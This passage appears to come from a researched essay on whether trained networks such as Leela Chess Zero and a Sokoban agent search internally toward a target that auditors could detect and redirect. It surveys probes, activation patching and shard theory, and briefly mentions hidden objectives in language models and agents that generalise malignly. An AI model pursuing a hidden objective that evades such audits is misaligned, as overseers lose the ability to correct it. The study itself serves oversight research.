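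The auditor's list of features also depends on which layers the auditor examines. In the trained network, probes detected threats and imbalance well in early layers but much less well in later ones. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. Some patterns clearly showed where pieces could move, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

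Stockfish's old evaluation was the kind of object that a feature-based audit looks for, because it added up 13 concept scores, each with a weight of 1. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson compared it with the neural network that replaced it, using probes and a linear formula fitted to the network's output. They found, among other differences, that the network can detect certain threats without any search.

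Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, found only a moderate correlation between how accurately a probe detects a concept in a network and how much that concept matters to the network's evaluation. An auditor who ranked a network's goals by how clearly the network represents them would often get the order wrong.

More recent work has shown that static concepts can be good for more than correlations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the policy of Leela Chess Zero. For each legal move, they computed how much the move would change one of Stockfish 8's concepts, such as the safety of the player's king. They then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability the network gave it:

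Δc = Σ π(move) · [c(position after the move) − c(present position)].

A positive result means that the network tends to choose moves that increase the concept. The researchers then altered the activations in the direction that most reduced the network's emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. The share of chess puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than with random changes of the same size. So the concept gave them control over the choice of moves. But their measure covers only one move ahead, and they expect the network to use features that do not correspond neatly to Stockfish's concepts.

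Automatic methods might fill the gaps in human lists, since sparse autoencoders have helped auditors uncover a hidden objective in a language model. But a feature with a clear label may still fail to respond to some texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected texts that activated a given feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B, had another model write similar texts, and checked whether the feature responded to them. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

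One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because the autoencoder has a separate feature for algebra. Making the autoencoder larger, the natural way to get a fuller list of features, lowered the average response rate. An auditor who measured the effect of the "mathematics" feature would therefore miss some of the cases that its label covers.

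### Evaluators that learn from search

Training can also teach a network to estimate the results of planning without an explicit search. For example, a search program can score many positions, and a network can learn to predict those scores from the positions alone.

Stockfish adopted this method in 2020. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small neural network that Stockfish's developers trained on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". In two tests of 60,000 and 40,000 games, the network gained about 90 Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, over the hand-written evaluation. *Chess AI* calls the network a "search depth multiplier". Stockfish still searches ahead from the current position, but it now ends each line with an estimate that already reflects some search beyond that point.

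The developers have since put more of this work into the evaluator. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, adds inputs to its network that show which pieces are under threat, and the project can now train its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela Chess Zero has evaluated. Leela's network also learns from search. According to Sandmann and colleagues, its policy learns to match how often the search visited each move, while its value output learns to predict the result of the game.

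Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of how much search a network can absorb, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games, taking 50 milliseconds for each of the 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program scores every legal move with the network and picks the highest-scoring one, without exploring sequences of moves.

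The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Memorization cannot explain this strength, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The starting position was in the training data for only 1.33% of the test puzzles, and Ruoss and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the program found the entire sequence of moves. They also compared the network with other systems in a tournament.

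| System | Explicit search when playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, which supplied its training scores | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

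The three families differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons between them are rough. But within each family, the program that searches is more than 400 points stronger. The networks have learned much of what search provides, but not all of it.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their transformer does approximate the scores, but a network can reproduce the results of a search without reproducing its steps. Its playing strength does not show whether it does some look-ahead internally or combines a very large number of patterns that happen to predict what a search would find.

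The scores also do not necessarily reveal the goal of the search. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded the chance of winning as 100%, however many moves the mate would take. A move that gives checkmate at once therefore gets the same training score as one that only keeps a later checkmate available. Even an auditor who understood the transformer's scores perfectly would find nothing in them that favours finishing the game in such a position. The robot that could flip its own switch posed the same difficulty, since its value was 1 in every setting.

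The units of a score are an equally poor guide to a target, because relabelling a scale does not change which move scores highest. From version 15.1, Stockfish reported its evaluations on a new scale, where +1 reflects the likelihood of winning instead of the value of a pawn. Someone who inferred the engine's target from these units might wrongly think it had switched from material to victory.

Probing the transformer has not yet settled how it works. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed the 270-million-parameter network for six human concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights. Their probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude the deeper layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way. However, a similar decline occurs in AlphaZero,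 where the later layers may no longer use the information or may store it differently.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions but otherwise plays much like ordinary chess. They report that the network falls to near amateur level in this variant. Their best probes, trained on ordinary chess, lost between 4 and 11 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the network relies on familiar patterns, which would fit a network that had learned the results of search without learning to plan. But the probes hadn't been trained on Chess960 positions either, so the drop doesn't show whether the network's representation failed or the probes did. The test set was also small, with 40 positions for each concept.

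The distinction matters to an auditor because a feature-based audit can be entirely right about one network and wrong about another that gives the same score in every setting the auditor has tried. Suppose someone trains a new network to copy the scores of the two-switch robot's planner while the door has its old wiring. The copy can learn a + b − 2ab without ever representing being inside. An audit under the old wiring gives the same weights for both networks, with R² = 1. If the copy has learned to ignore m, the formula will still describe it completely after the door is rewired, but the planner's scores will change to ab.

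## The reply that most networks have no separate target

The network that learned to copy the planner's scores has only a formula and no target for an auditor to find. Critics of the original argument think most trained networks are more like the copy than the planner. If they are right, the argument is valid but rarely applies. Looking for a single target could even do harm, because an auditor who expects one may mistake one of many influences for the network's goal.

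### The cost of search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may favour search because a general method has a shorter description than a long list of responses. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replies that this ignores the computation and memory that search uses when the network runs. Both are limited for each decision, and whatever search uses could have gone into a better direct policy. In his view, gradient descent favours short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to outweigh this disadvantage. He limits the objection to search, and allows that training might produce networks that steer towards outcomes in other ways.

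Hubinger and colleagues themselves accept much of this in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. Developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, and it then makes sense for training to do the optimization in advance and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics. Their exceptions are Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs at the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' tournament showed that training had not made this search redundant for AlphaZero or Leela.

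Even if a network searches, the heuristics that generate its plans could still determine most of its behaviour, as the commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued. The target's influence then depends on how often those heuristics generate plans that serve it.

Suppose a network proposes n plans at random and carries out the one its evaluation function scores highest. The function scores every plan that ends in outcome B above every plan that doesn't, but each proposal has only a probability p of ending in B. The probability that the network pursues B is

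P(B) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the network pursues B about 10% of the time with ten proposals, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000. An auditor who read the evaluation function perfectly would predict B every time, but would be wrong about 90% of the time with ten proposals.

For a network like this, the auditor mainly needs to know what makes it propose one kind of plan rather than another. That depends on the present situation, so it makes sense to list features and their effects on the proposals. But the target still matters if the network later gets more computing time. Going from ten proposals to 1,000 would make a rare outcome the usual one without any change to the weights, and an audit based on the earlier behaviour would miss this.

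Training may also favor a little selection even in networks that rely mostly on generating good proposals. If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution and the network can judge it accurately, the best of 100 plans will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The amount of computation search requires is a good reason to doubt that networks compare enormous numbers of complete plans, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they compare a few.

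### Steering without search

A system can also steer reliably towards an outcome without comparing plans. *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. *Selection* means trying possibilities, getting feedback on each and keeping the best, as an algorithm does when it tests many bridge designs and outputs one. *Control* means acting in a situation where only one course of events will happen and every step affects what is possible later. A heat-seeking missile is an example, because it has only one flight and has to correct its course on the way.

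A thermostat is a simple controller. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off. It does not predict several possible outcomes and choose the warmest. An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature, but according to the essay, other systems of this kind need not. They may link what they sense to how they respond through many sensors and actuators, none of which stores the target.

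A room with two devices shows how this can happen. Let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius. A heater produces 30 − T units of heat and a cooler removes 2(T − 15). Between 15 and 30 degrees, the temperature changes in proportion to

(30 − T) − 2(T − 15) = −3(T − 20).

The room settles at 20 degrees whether it starts warmer or colder, but neither device contains the number 20. If someone installs a stronger cooler that removes 3(T − 15), the room settles at 18.75 instead. An auditor who looked inside the devices for a stored target would find nothing, but could calculate exactly where the room would settle by recording how each device responds to the present temperature. The feature-based audit is the right method here, although the auditor also has to know about the room. With the original cooler, for example, an open window that lets out 6 units of heat would bring the temperature down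 to 18.

In alignment research, a mesa-searcher is a trained network that searches internally, and a mesa-controller is one that steers without searching. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only mesa-searchers. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the most useful definition would not require explicit search. *asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* goes further and denies any hard boundary between a pile of simple routines and a system that reasons about outcomes.

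Even an agent that adapts to new situations may be a mesa-controller, so improvement after training has ended is poor evidence of search. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose among several images, each with an unknown reward. It could pick the image that gave the best rewards over the last ten steps 90% of the time, and otherwise pick one at random. Its results would improve as it gained experience, even with frozen weights, but it would never predict the consequences of a plan.

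However, a system without search can still have a target. *Selection vs Control* suggests that a guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without considering alternative courses. An auditor could read the target's location from such a missile. Showing that a network does not search is therefore not enough to show that it has no separate target.

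A network without search can still be unsafe. *malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical agent that plays Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, by switching between heuristics depending on the situation. If the pad is always red in training, one heuristic may depend on the colour red, and the agent could then fly skilfully to the wrong place when something else is red. A feature-based audit is well suited to finding this fault if the auditor varies the pad's colour and position separately.

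Some people still think search deserves special attention, because a searching network should keep choosing actions that serve its objective when its surroundings change, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working. They are not confident about this, since a controller might also behave coherently in a wide range of situations. But if they are right, counting networks is the wrong way to judge the original argument, because most networks could lack a separate target while the few that stay competent in unfamiliar situations have one.

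### Several goals in one network

Shard theory is an informal account of learned values that alignment researchers developed on LessWrong. It holds that training builds up many context-dependent influences on a network's decisions, called shards, instead of one objective. A shard forms in the situations where it led to reward, and similar situations activate it later. One simple way to write this down is

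score(a | s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) · uᵢ(a, s).

Here uᵢ is how strongly shard i favours action a, and gᵢ(s) is how active that shard is in situation s.

A warehouse robot might have two shards. One favours the address on its parcel with a strength of 1 whenever it is carrying a parcel. The other favours the charging dock with a strength of 2(1 − b), where b is the battery level from 0 to 1. With a parcel on board, the robot heads for the dock when b is below 0.5 and for the address when b is above it. An auditor who looked for a single target and tested the robot only with a full battery would conclude that it aims to deliver parcels. One who tested it only with a nearly empty battery would think that it aims to reach the dock. Neither would have found the goal of the robot as a whole. An auditor who listed features would notice that the battery level determines where the robot goes when it has a parcel.

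One can always describe this robot as having a single objective that depends on the battery, because any behaviour fits some reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. A claim about the objective is useful only if it correctly predicts what the robot will do in situations the auditor has not yet tried.

Shard theory allows networks to plan. Once the charging shard is active, the robot might search for a route to the dock, and the delivery shard could use the same route planner. The theory's defenders can even use the argument from compression, since a network that generates suitable goals from its surroundings may be simpler than one that memorises every goal. Each of that network's searches would have a target, but no single target would explain its behaviour. Researchers have reported something like this in a maze-solving network.

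Search may also be hard to separate from heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that an auditor should expect search-like abilities to be mixed with a messy stack of heuristics and spread through the network, rather than contained in a clean module that resembles Monte Carlo tree search. It argues that current models probably have these abilities already and that the abilities will improve as models become more powerful. If so, the question of whether a network searches may have no yes-or-no answer, and an auditor would have to ask how much a particular decision depends on comparing predicted outcomes.

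### The argument that general competence requires search

The best-developed answer to these objections is that heuristics alone will not cope with long and unfamiliar tasks. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) starts with the work of a man he knows. Over two years, the man had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas, among other tasks. He did most of these only once, so he can't have learned a separate set of heuristics for each.

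According to johnswentworth, the requirement is general-purpose search, a process that accepts any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The definition leaves open how the process works, so it need not list complete plans and discard the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour in the calendar, because time is short, and only then picks a shop near wherever they will be. The first step rules out most possible trips without considering any individually.

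Breaking a problem into parts saves a lot of work. Suppose a route has ten steps with ten options at each, for a total of 10¹⁰ complete routes. A planner that fixes a halfway point has two five-step problems with 10⁵ routes each, so it checks only 200,000 routes. Even if it tries ten halfway points, it checks only two million. This is why johnswentworth expects a search process that can accept new targets. Each part of the problem has its own target, and reusing one process for all of them is more compact than building a new one for each.

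General-purpose search still needs heuristics, but it can produce them as it goes. One method is to ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide. Ignoring the walls of a maze leaves a straight line to the exit, which suggests exploring first in directions that reduce the straight-line distance. This heuristic works for many different exits. johnswentworth argues that good heuristics generally depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A critic could reply that specialised heuristics may not transfer to a new target.

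Vendrov found this partly convincing. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, he called general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting learned search. He thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly, and not to transformers. He still rejected the claim that training favours compact programs. That claim assumes that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov argued that if language models had so many idle parameters, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that having half the parameters idle would already be a lot, and the exchange did not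 settle the question.

Another argument for search does not depend on compression. Thane Ruthenis pointed out in a comment on the same post that agents in the real world often meet new problems. They can't have memorised the answers, so if failure is fatal, only agents that can work out new answers will survive. How strongly this applies to a trained network depends on how varied its training is.

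If johnswentworth is right, capable networks contain a process that accepts targets, but they need not contain one fixed target. The man with the varied job pursues housing one day and shipping the next, and something else in his mind sets each task. In the comments on his earlier retargeting proposal, johnswentworth accepted that a network might work this way, and said he would want to replace only the target of the outermost search, the one that calls all the others. His critic asked what the objective of such a system would be. If context-dependent influences choose the outermost target, an auditor must study those influences, even if the network is an excellent planner. General competence is therefore much stronger evidence that networks search than that each has a single goal.

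### Observations that would separate the two views

Success on one unfamiliar task would be weak evidence of general-purpose search, because old heuristics may happen to fit it. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on johnswentworth's post, proposed testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics suited to a new problem or only reuses a few old ones. A suitable test would introduce a rule that makes the old heuristics misleading but leaves the agent enough information to predict the effects of its actions. General-purpose search would be the better explanation if the agent succeeded from the first attempt, with many different goals and over long tasks. If it fell back on its old heuristics, that would support the critics' view.

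Whether the agent has one goal or several is a separate matter. Suppose the warehouse robot has a parcel and a 60% charge, but the route is unusually long and needs 70%. With the two shards described above, it sets out anyway, then turns back towards the dock when its charge falls below 50%. A planner whose target is delivered parcels charges first, because it predicts that it would otherwise fail. The route has to be longer than any in training, because otherwise a robot that charges first could just have learned a rule about charging before long trips.

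Editing the network's internals would give the clearest evidence of whether it has a separate target. If one target guides all its choices, changing how the network scores a predicted outcome should redirect it in every context where it can reach that outcome, without making it worse at planning. If it has several context-dependent goals, the same edit should work only in some contexts. If it has no separate target, edits strong enough to change the outcome should also tend to damage its competence. Failing to find an edit that redirects the network without such damage would be weaker evidence than finding one, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong part of the network.

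## Whether trained game-playing networks look ahead

Redirecting a network's search is hard without knowing whether the network represents future moves. If it never uses future moves to choose its present one, it has no predicted outcomes to score against a target. Researchers have studied this question most closely in two networks, one that plays chess and one that solves Sokoban puzzles.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

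Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without the tree search it normally runs with. The network processes each position once and gives each legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each word or part of a word. It scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored in the vectors of the squares those moves involve. They count each side's turn as a move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next.

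Many chess positions need no calculation, so "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on puzzles selected to require it. The selection started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a known best line of play, and used a tiny network with 390,000 parameters as a stand-in for simple heuristics. A puzzle was kept only if the tiny network gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of 10% or less, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the second is in doubt. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

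They then used activation patching. To alter a position, they added or removed a pawn or moved another piece. They chose changes that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but had little effect on the tiny network. The change therefore mattered for a reason that the tiny network had missed. They copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered position into the original, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the winning move,

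log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is its probability.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Each puzzle has 61 squares besides this one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands. The largest effect among those 61 averaged only 0.55 across puzzles, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

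The square where patching has the largest effect changes from layer to layer. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, it is the altered square in early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in late layers. Information must therefore move from the future move's square to the present move's square. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between squares, and each head gives a weight to every pair of squares.

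Patching L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

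Other heads seem to help work out the consequences of future moves. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could pick up what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, they stopped the heads for the matching piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, except to the square the piece came from. They used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

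Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's landing square. The probe copies the way L12H12 computes its weights. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y is the activation vector on square y, h₁ is the vector on the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. The highest-scoring square is the prediction. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92% of the puzzles they had held back for testing. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so it was not simply working out the line for itself from the board.

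All these numbers come from puzzles chosen to call for look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. They chose the filters by inspecting puzzles and did not tune them on the results, so the selection probably didn't create the effect. But the results don't show how often look-ahead occurs in ordinary play. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles where the network reaches the right answer in its middle layers but doesn't output it.

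The filters also selected for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece. Where the two squares differ, all the effects are weaker. L12H12 also behaves differently in these puzzles, because removing its one supposedly crucial weight does less damage than removing all the others. The head may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices.

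Chess may also be an unusually favourable case for look-ahead, because training Leela's policy to match a tree search rewards it for anticipating what the search would find.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, asked how far ahead the same network looks and whether it follows more than one line of play. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In class 112, for example, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, while in class 123 all three land on different squares.

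Probes could decode the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh, though even the seventh was easier to decode than in a random network. In patching experiments, the fifth move's square mattered a lot in the class 11223 but hardly at all in 11233. L12H12 was the most important attention head in the class 112, especially in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17 had more effect in longer lines without a checkmate. No single head had a strong effect in the class 123.

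The network therefore does not run a single look-ahead routine, but parts of it seem reusable. The attention head L12H12 appears to respond to the same pattern of squares in moves one to three and in moves three to five, which a separate rule for each distance would not explain. Probes can decode the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, yet patching their squares has no significant direct effect when those squares differ from those of the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

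One might expect stronger players to look further ahead, and a stronger network to need more layers to do so. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested a similar idea on Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so its skill can change while its weights stay fixed. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, measured the effect on a move's score, and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by effect. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper for forks, depending on the forking piece.

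However, this shift did not depend on how far ahead the network would need to look. Litman compared the winning move in each puzzle with the network's best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.154 layers for checkmate in one move, 0.098 for checkmate in two and 0.115 for checkmate in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. Even blunders shifted to later layers. This network relies more on later layers at higher skill, but the result is not evidence that it looks further ahead.

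Search requires a choice between lines, so looking further along one line is not enough. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the *alternative* line's third move often raised the odds of the main line's first move, and the reverse also held. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines.

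A network that searched would behave this way, but so would a simpler one. The probabilities have to add up to one. When two moves A and B share nearly all of the probability, the log odds of A are roughly the difference between their raw scores:

log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) ≈ z_A − z_B.

Lowering B's score raises the odds of A, even if the network computes each score independently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that in each line, later moves support the first move, but weaker evidence that the network compares the lines before its final layer. In puzzles where both lines have the 112 pattern, L12H12 seems to carry information along each line separately.

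A newer Leela network shows a similar separation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated every layer with sparse features, using methods related to the sparse autoencoder. They measured how much each feature affected the probability of a move, and listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared 7.05% of their combined features. This fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. Two random selections of features would share 0.17%.

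The features for one move also had little influence on those for the other. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%. The network seems to work on its candidate moves in parallel. Its design encourages this, because the network computes each move's score from that move's own two squares.

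A network that evaluates moves in parallel could still be searching. If each move's score reflected its predicted outcome, choosing the highest-scoring move would select the best plan, and the comparison would happen at the output. Nobody has shown that Leela's scores work like this in general, and one of Lin and colleagues' positions suggests that they sometimes don't. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which seems irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the queen capture to 91.7%. A planner that reliably compared outcomes and preferred checkmate would have chosen it with the pawn still on the board. However, this is a single position where the network's preference was split between moves. Lin and colleagues also describe a position where they recover the look-ahead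 that Jenner and colleagues reported.

Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned many patterns such as "a knight can go to g6 and a rook can reach h4", and h4 would then matter to the choice only because it is part of the pattern. Jenner and colleagues' experiment with the piece-movement heads is harder to explain this way, because it left the third move readable and blocked information about what the piece could do next. But a pattern can include that information too. Pattern matching is a less persuasive explanation when a plan runs to dozens of steps.

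### A Sokoban network and its plans

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The standard levels have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the reward is −0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level.

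Like Bush and colleagues, they studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal state from one step to the next. The version both teams studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, with each run called a tick. At every layer, the state includes a set of numbers for each square of the board, so it is fairly easy to check what the network stores about that square.

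The DRC is also model-free, meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. Even so, Guez and colleagues found that it solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

To test whether the agent plans, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never, and the correct answer is known only after the episode ends. Each probe reads just 32 numbers stored at the square and has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the level itself.

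The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer could score well on plain accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over the five answers. The probes did far better on the network's state than on the raw board. Their answers, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing.

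The arrows could still be a by-product that the network never uses. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 25 in which it can push a box by a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each kind. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They edited the state at selected squares,

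g′ = g + w,

where g is the original activation vector and w is the probe's vector for the answer they wanted. They added "never" along the short route, and a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares it with edits that used random probes of similar size.

| Layer edited | Longer walk, trained probe | Longer walk, random probe | Longer push, trained probe | Longer push, random probe |
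|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit supplies only the ban and the first step, and the network has to work out the rest of the longer route. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changes along with the behaviour. The random probes varied widely, so their averages are rough. Another weakness is that these levels leave the agent little choice. The edits repeat "never" along the short route at every step, and an agent that simply treated those squares as closed would also take the long one.

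Taufeeque and colleagues raise the related objection that most of these simple levels don't require long-term planning. They ran their tests on the hardest standard levels, which a greedy player cannot solve. Their probe for the direction of future box movements had an F1 score of 86.4%, and it correctly predicted at least 90% of the movements 50 steps before they happened. They then made the smallest edit to the network's state that would change the probe's reading.

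The agent's behaviour changed as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

Edits based on their probe for the agent's own movements worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure, even though the probe had an F1 score of 72.3%. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, had changed the agent's walking route almost every time. The two teams trained separate networks, edited them differently and used different levels, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. But an auditor should not assume an edit that works in a simple level will work in a hard one.

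### What extra thinking time changes

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks. These scores measure how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so the rise alone is evidence that the plan settles, but not that it improves. Evidence that it improves comes from the number of levels solved. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps.

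Extra thinking time mostly helps the agent avoid greedy mistakes. Without thinking steps, the agent failed some levels that it solved with six, and in those levels it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time helped more in levels with longer solutions.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps of experience, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans were easier to read also tended to solve more additional levels when given time to wait.

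The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They propose that the agent does this to gain time when its plan isn't ready. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 score was 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at similar times outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

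Two interventions support this explanation. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of its early cycles. When cycles were replaced with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

The board does not change while the agent waits, so every static feature has the same value before and after six thinking steps, but the agent may choose a different action. No formula based only on the board could predict both choices. The auditor would also need to know how far the plan had developed, and that information is in the network's state.

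The network's planning also works on some boards larger than any in training. The original output stage accepts only one board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next action from each square. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions. It also solved long zigzag corridors on grids of up to 15 × 15 squares, but failed at 16 × 16 however much computing time it had. Memorized solutions to small boards would not explain these successes, so the network seems to have learned a procedure that extends to new boards, up to a limit.

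### Whether the Sokoban network searches

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans as well as forming them. They look for evidence of evaluation in how the decoded arrows change over time. In one level, the arrows first show an attractive but impossible route, then a longer one. In another, the network changes the target that a box is heading for. Paths also grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several growing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. They present these examples as qualitative evidence.

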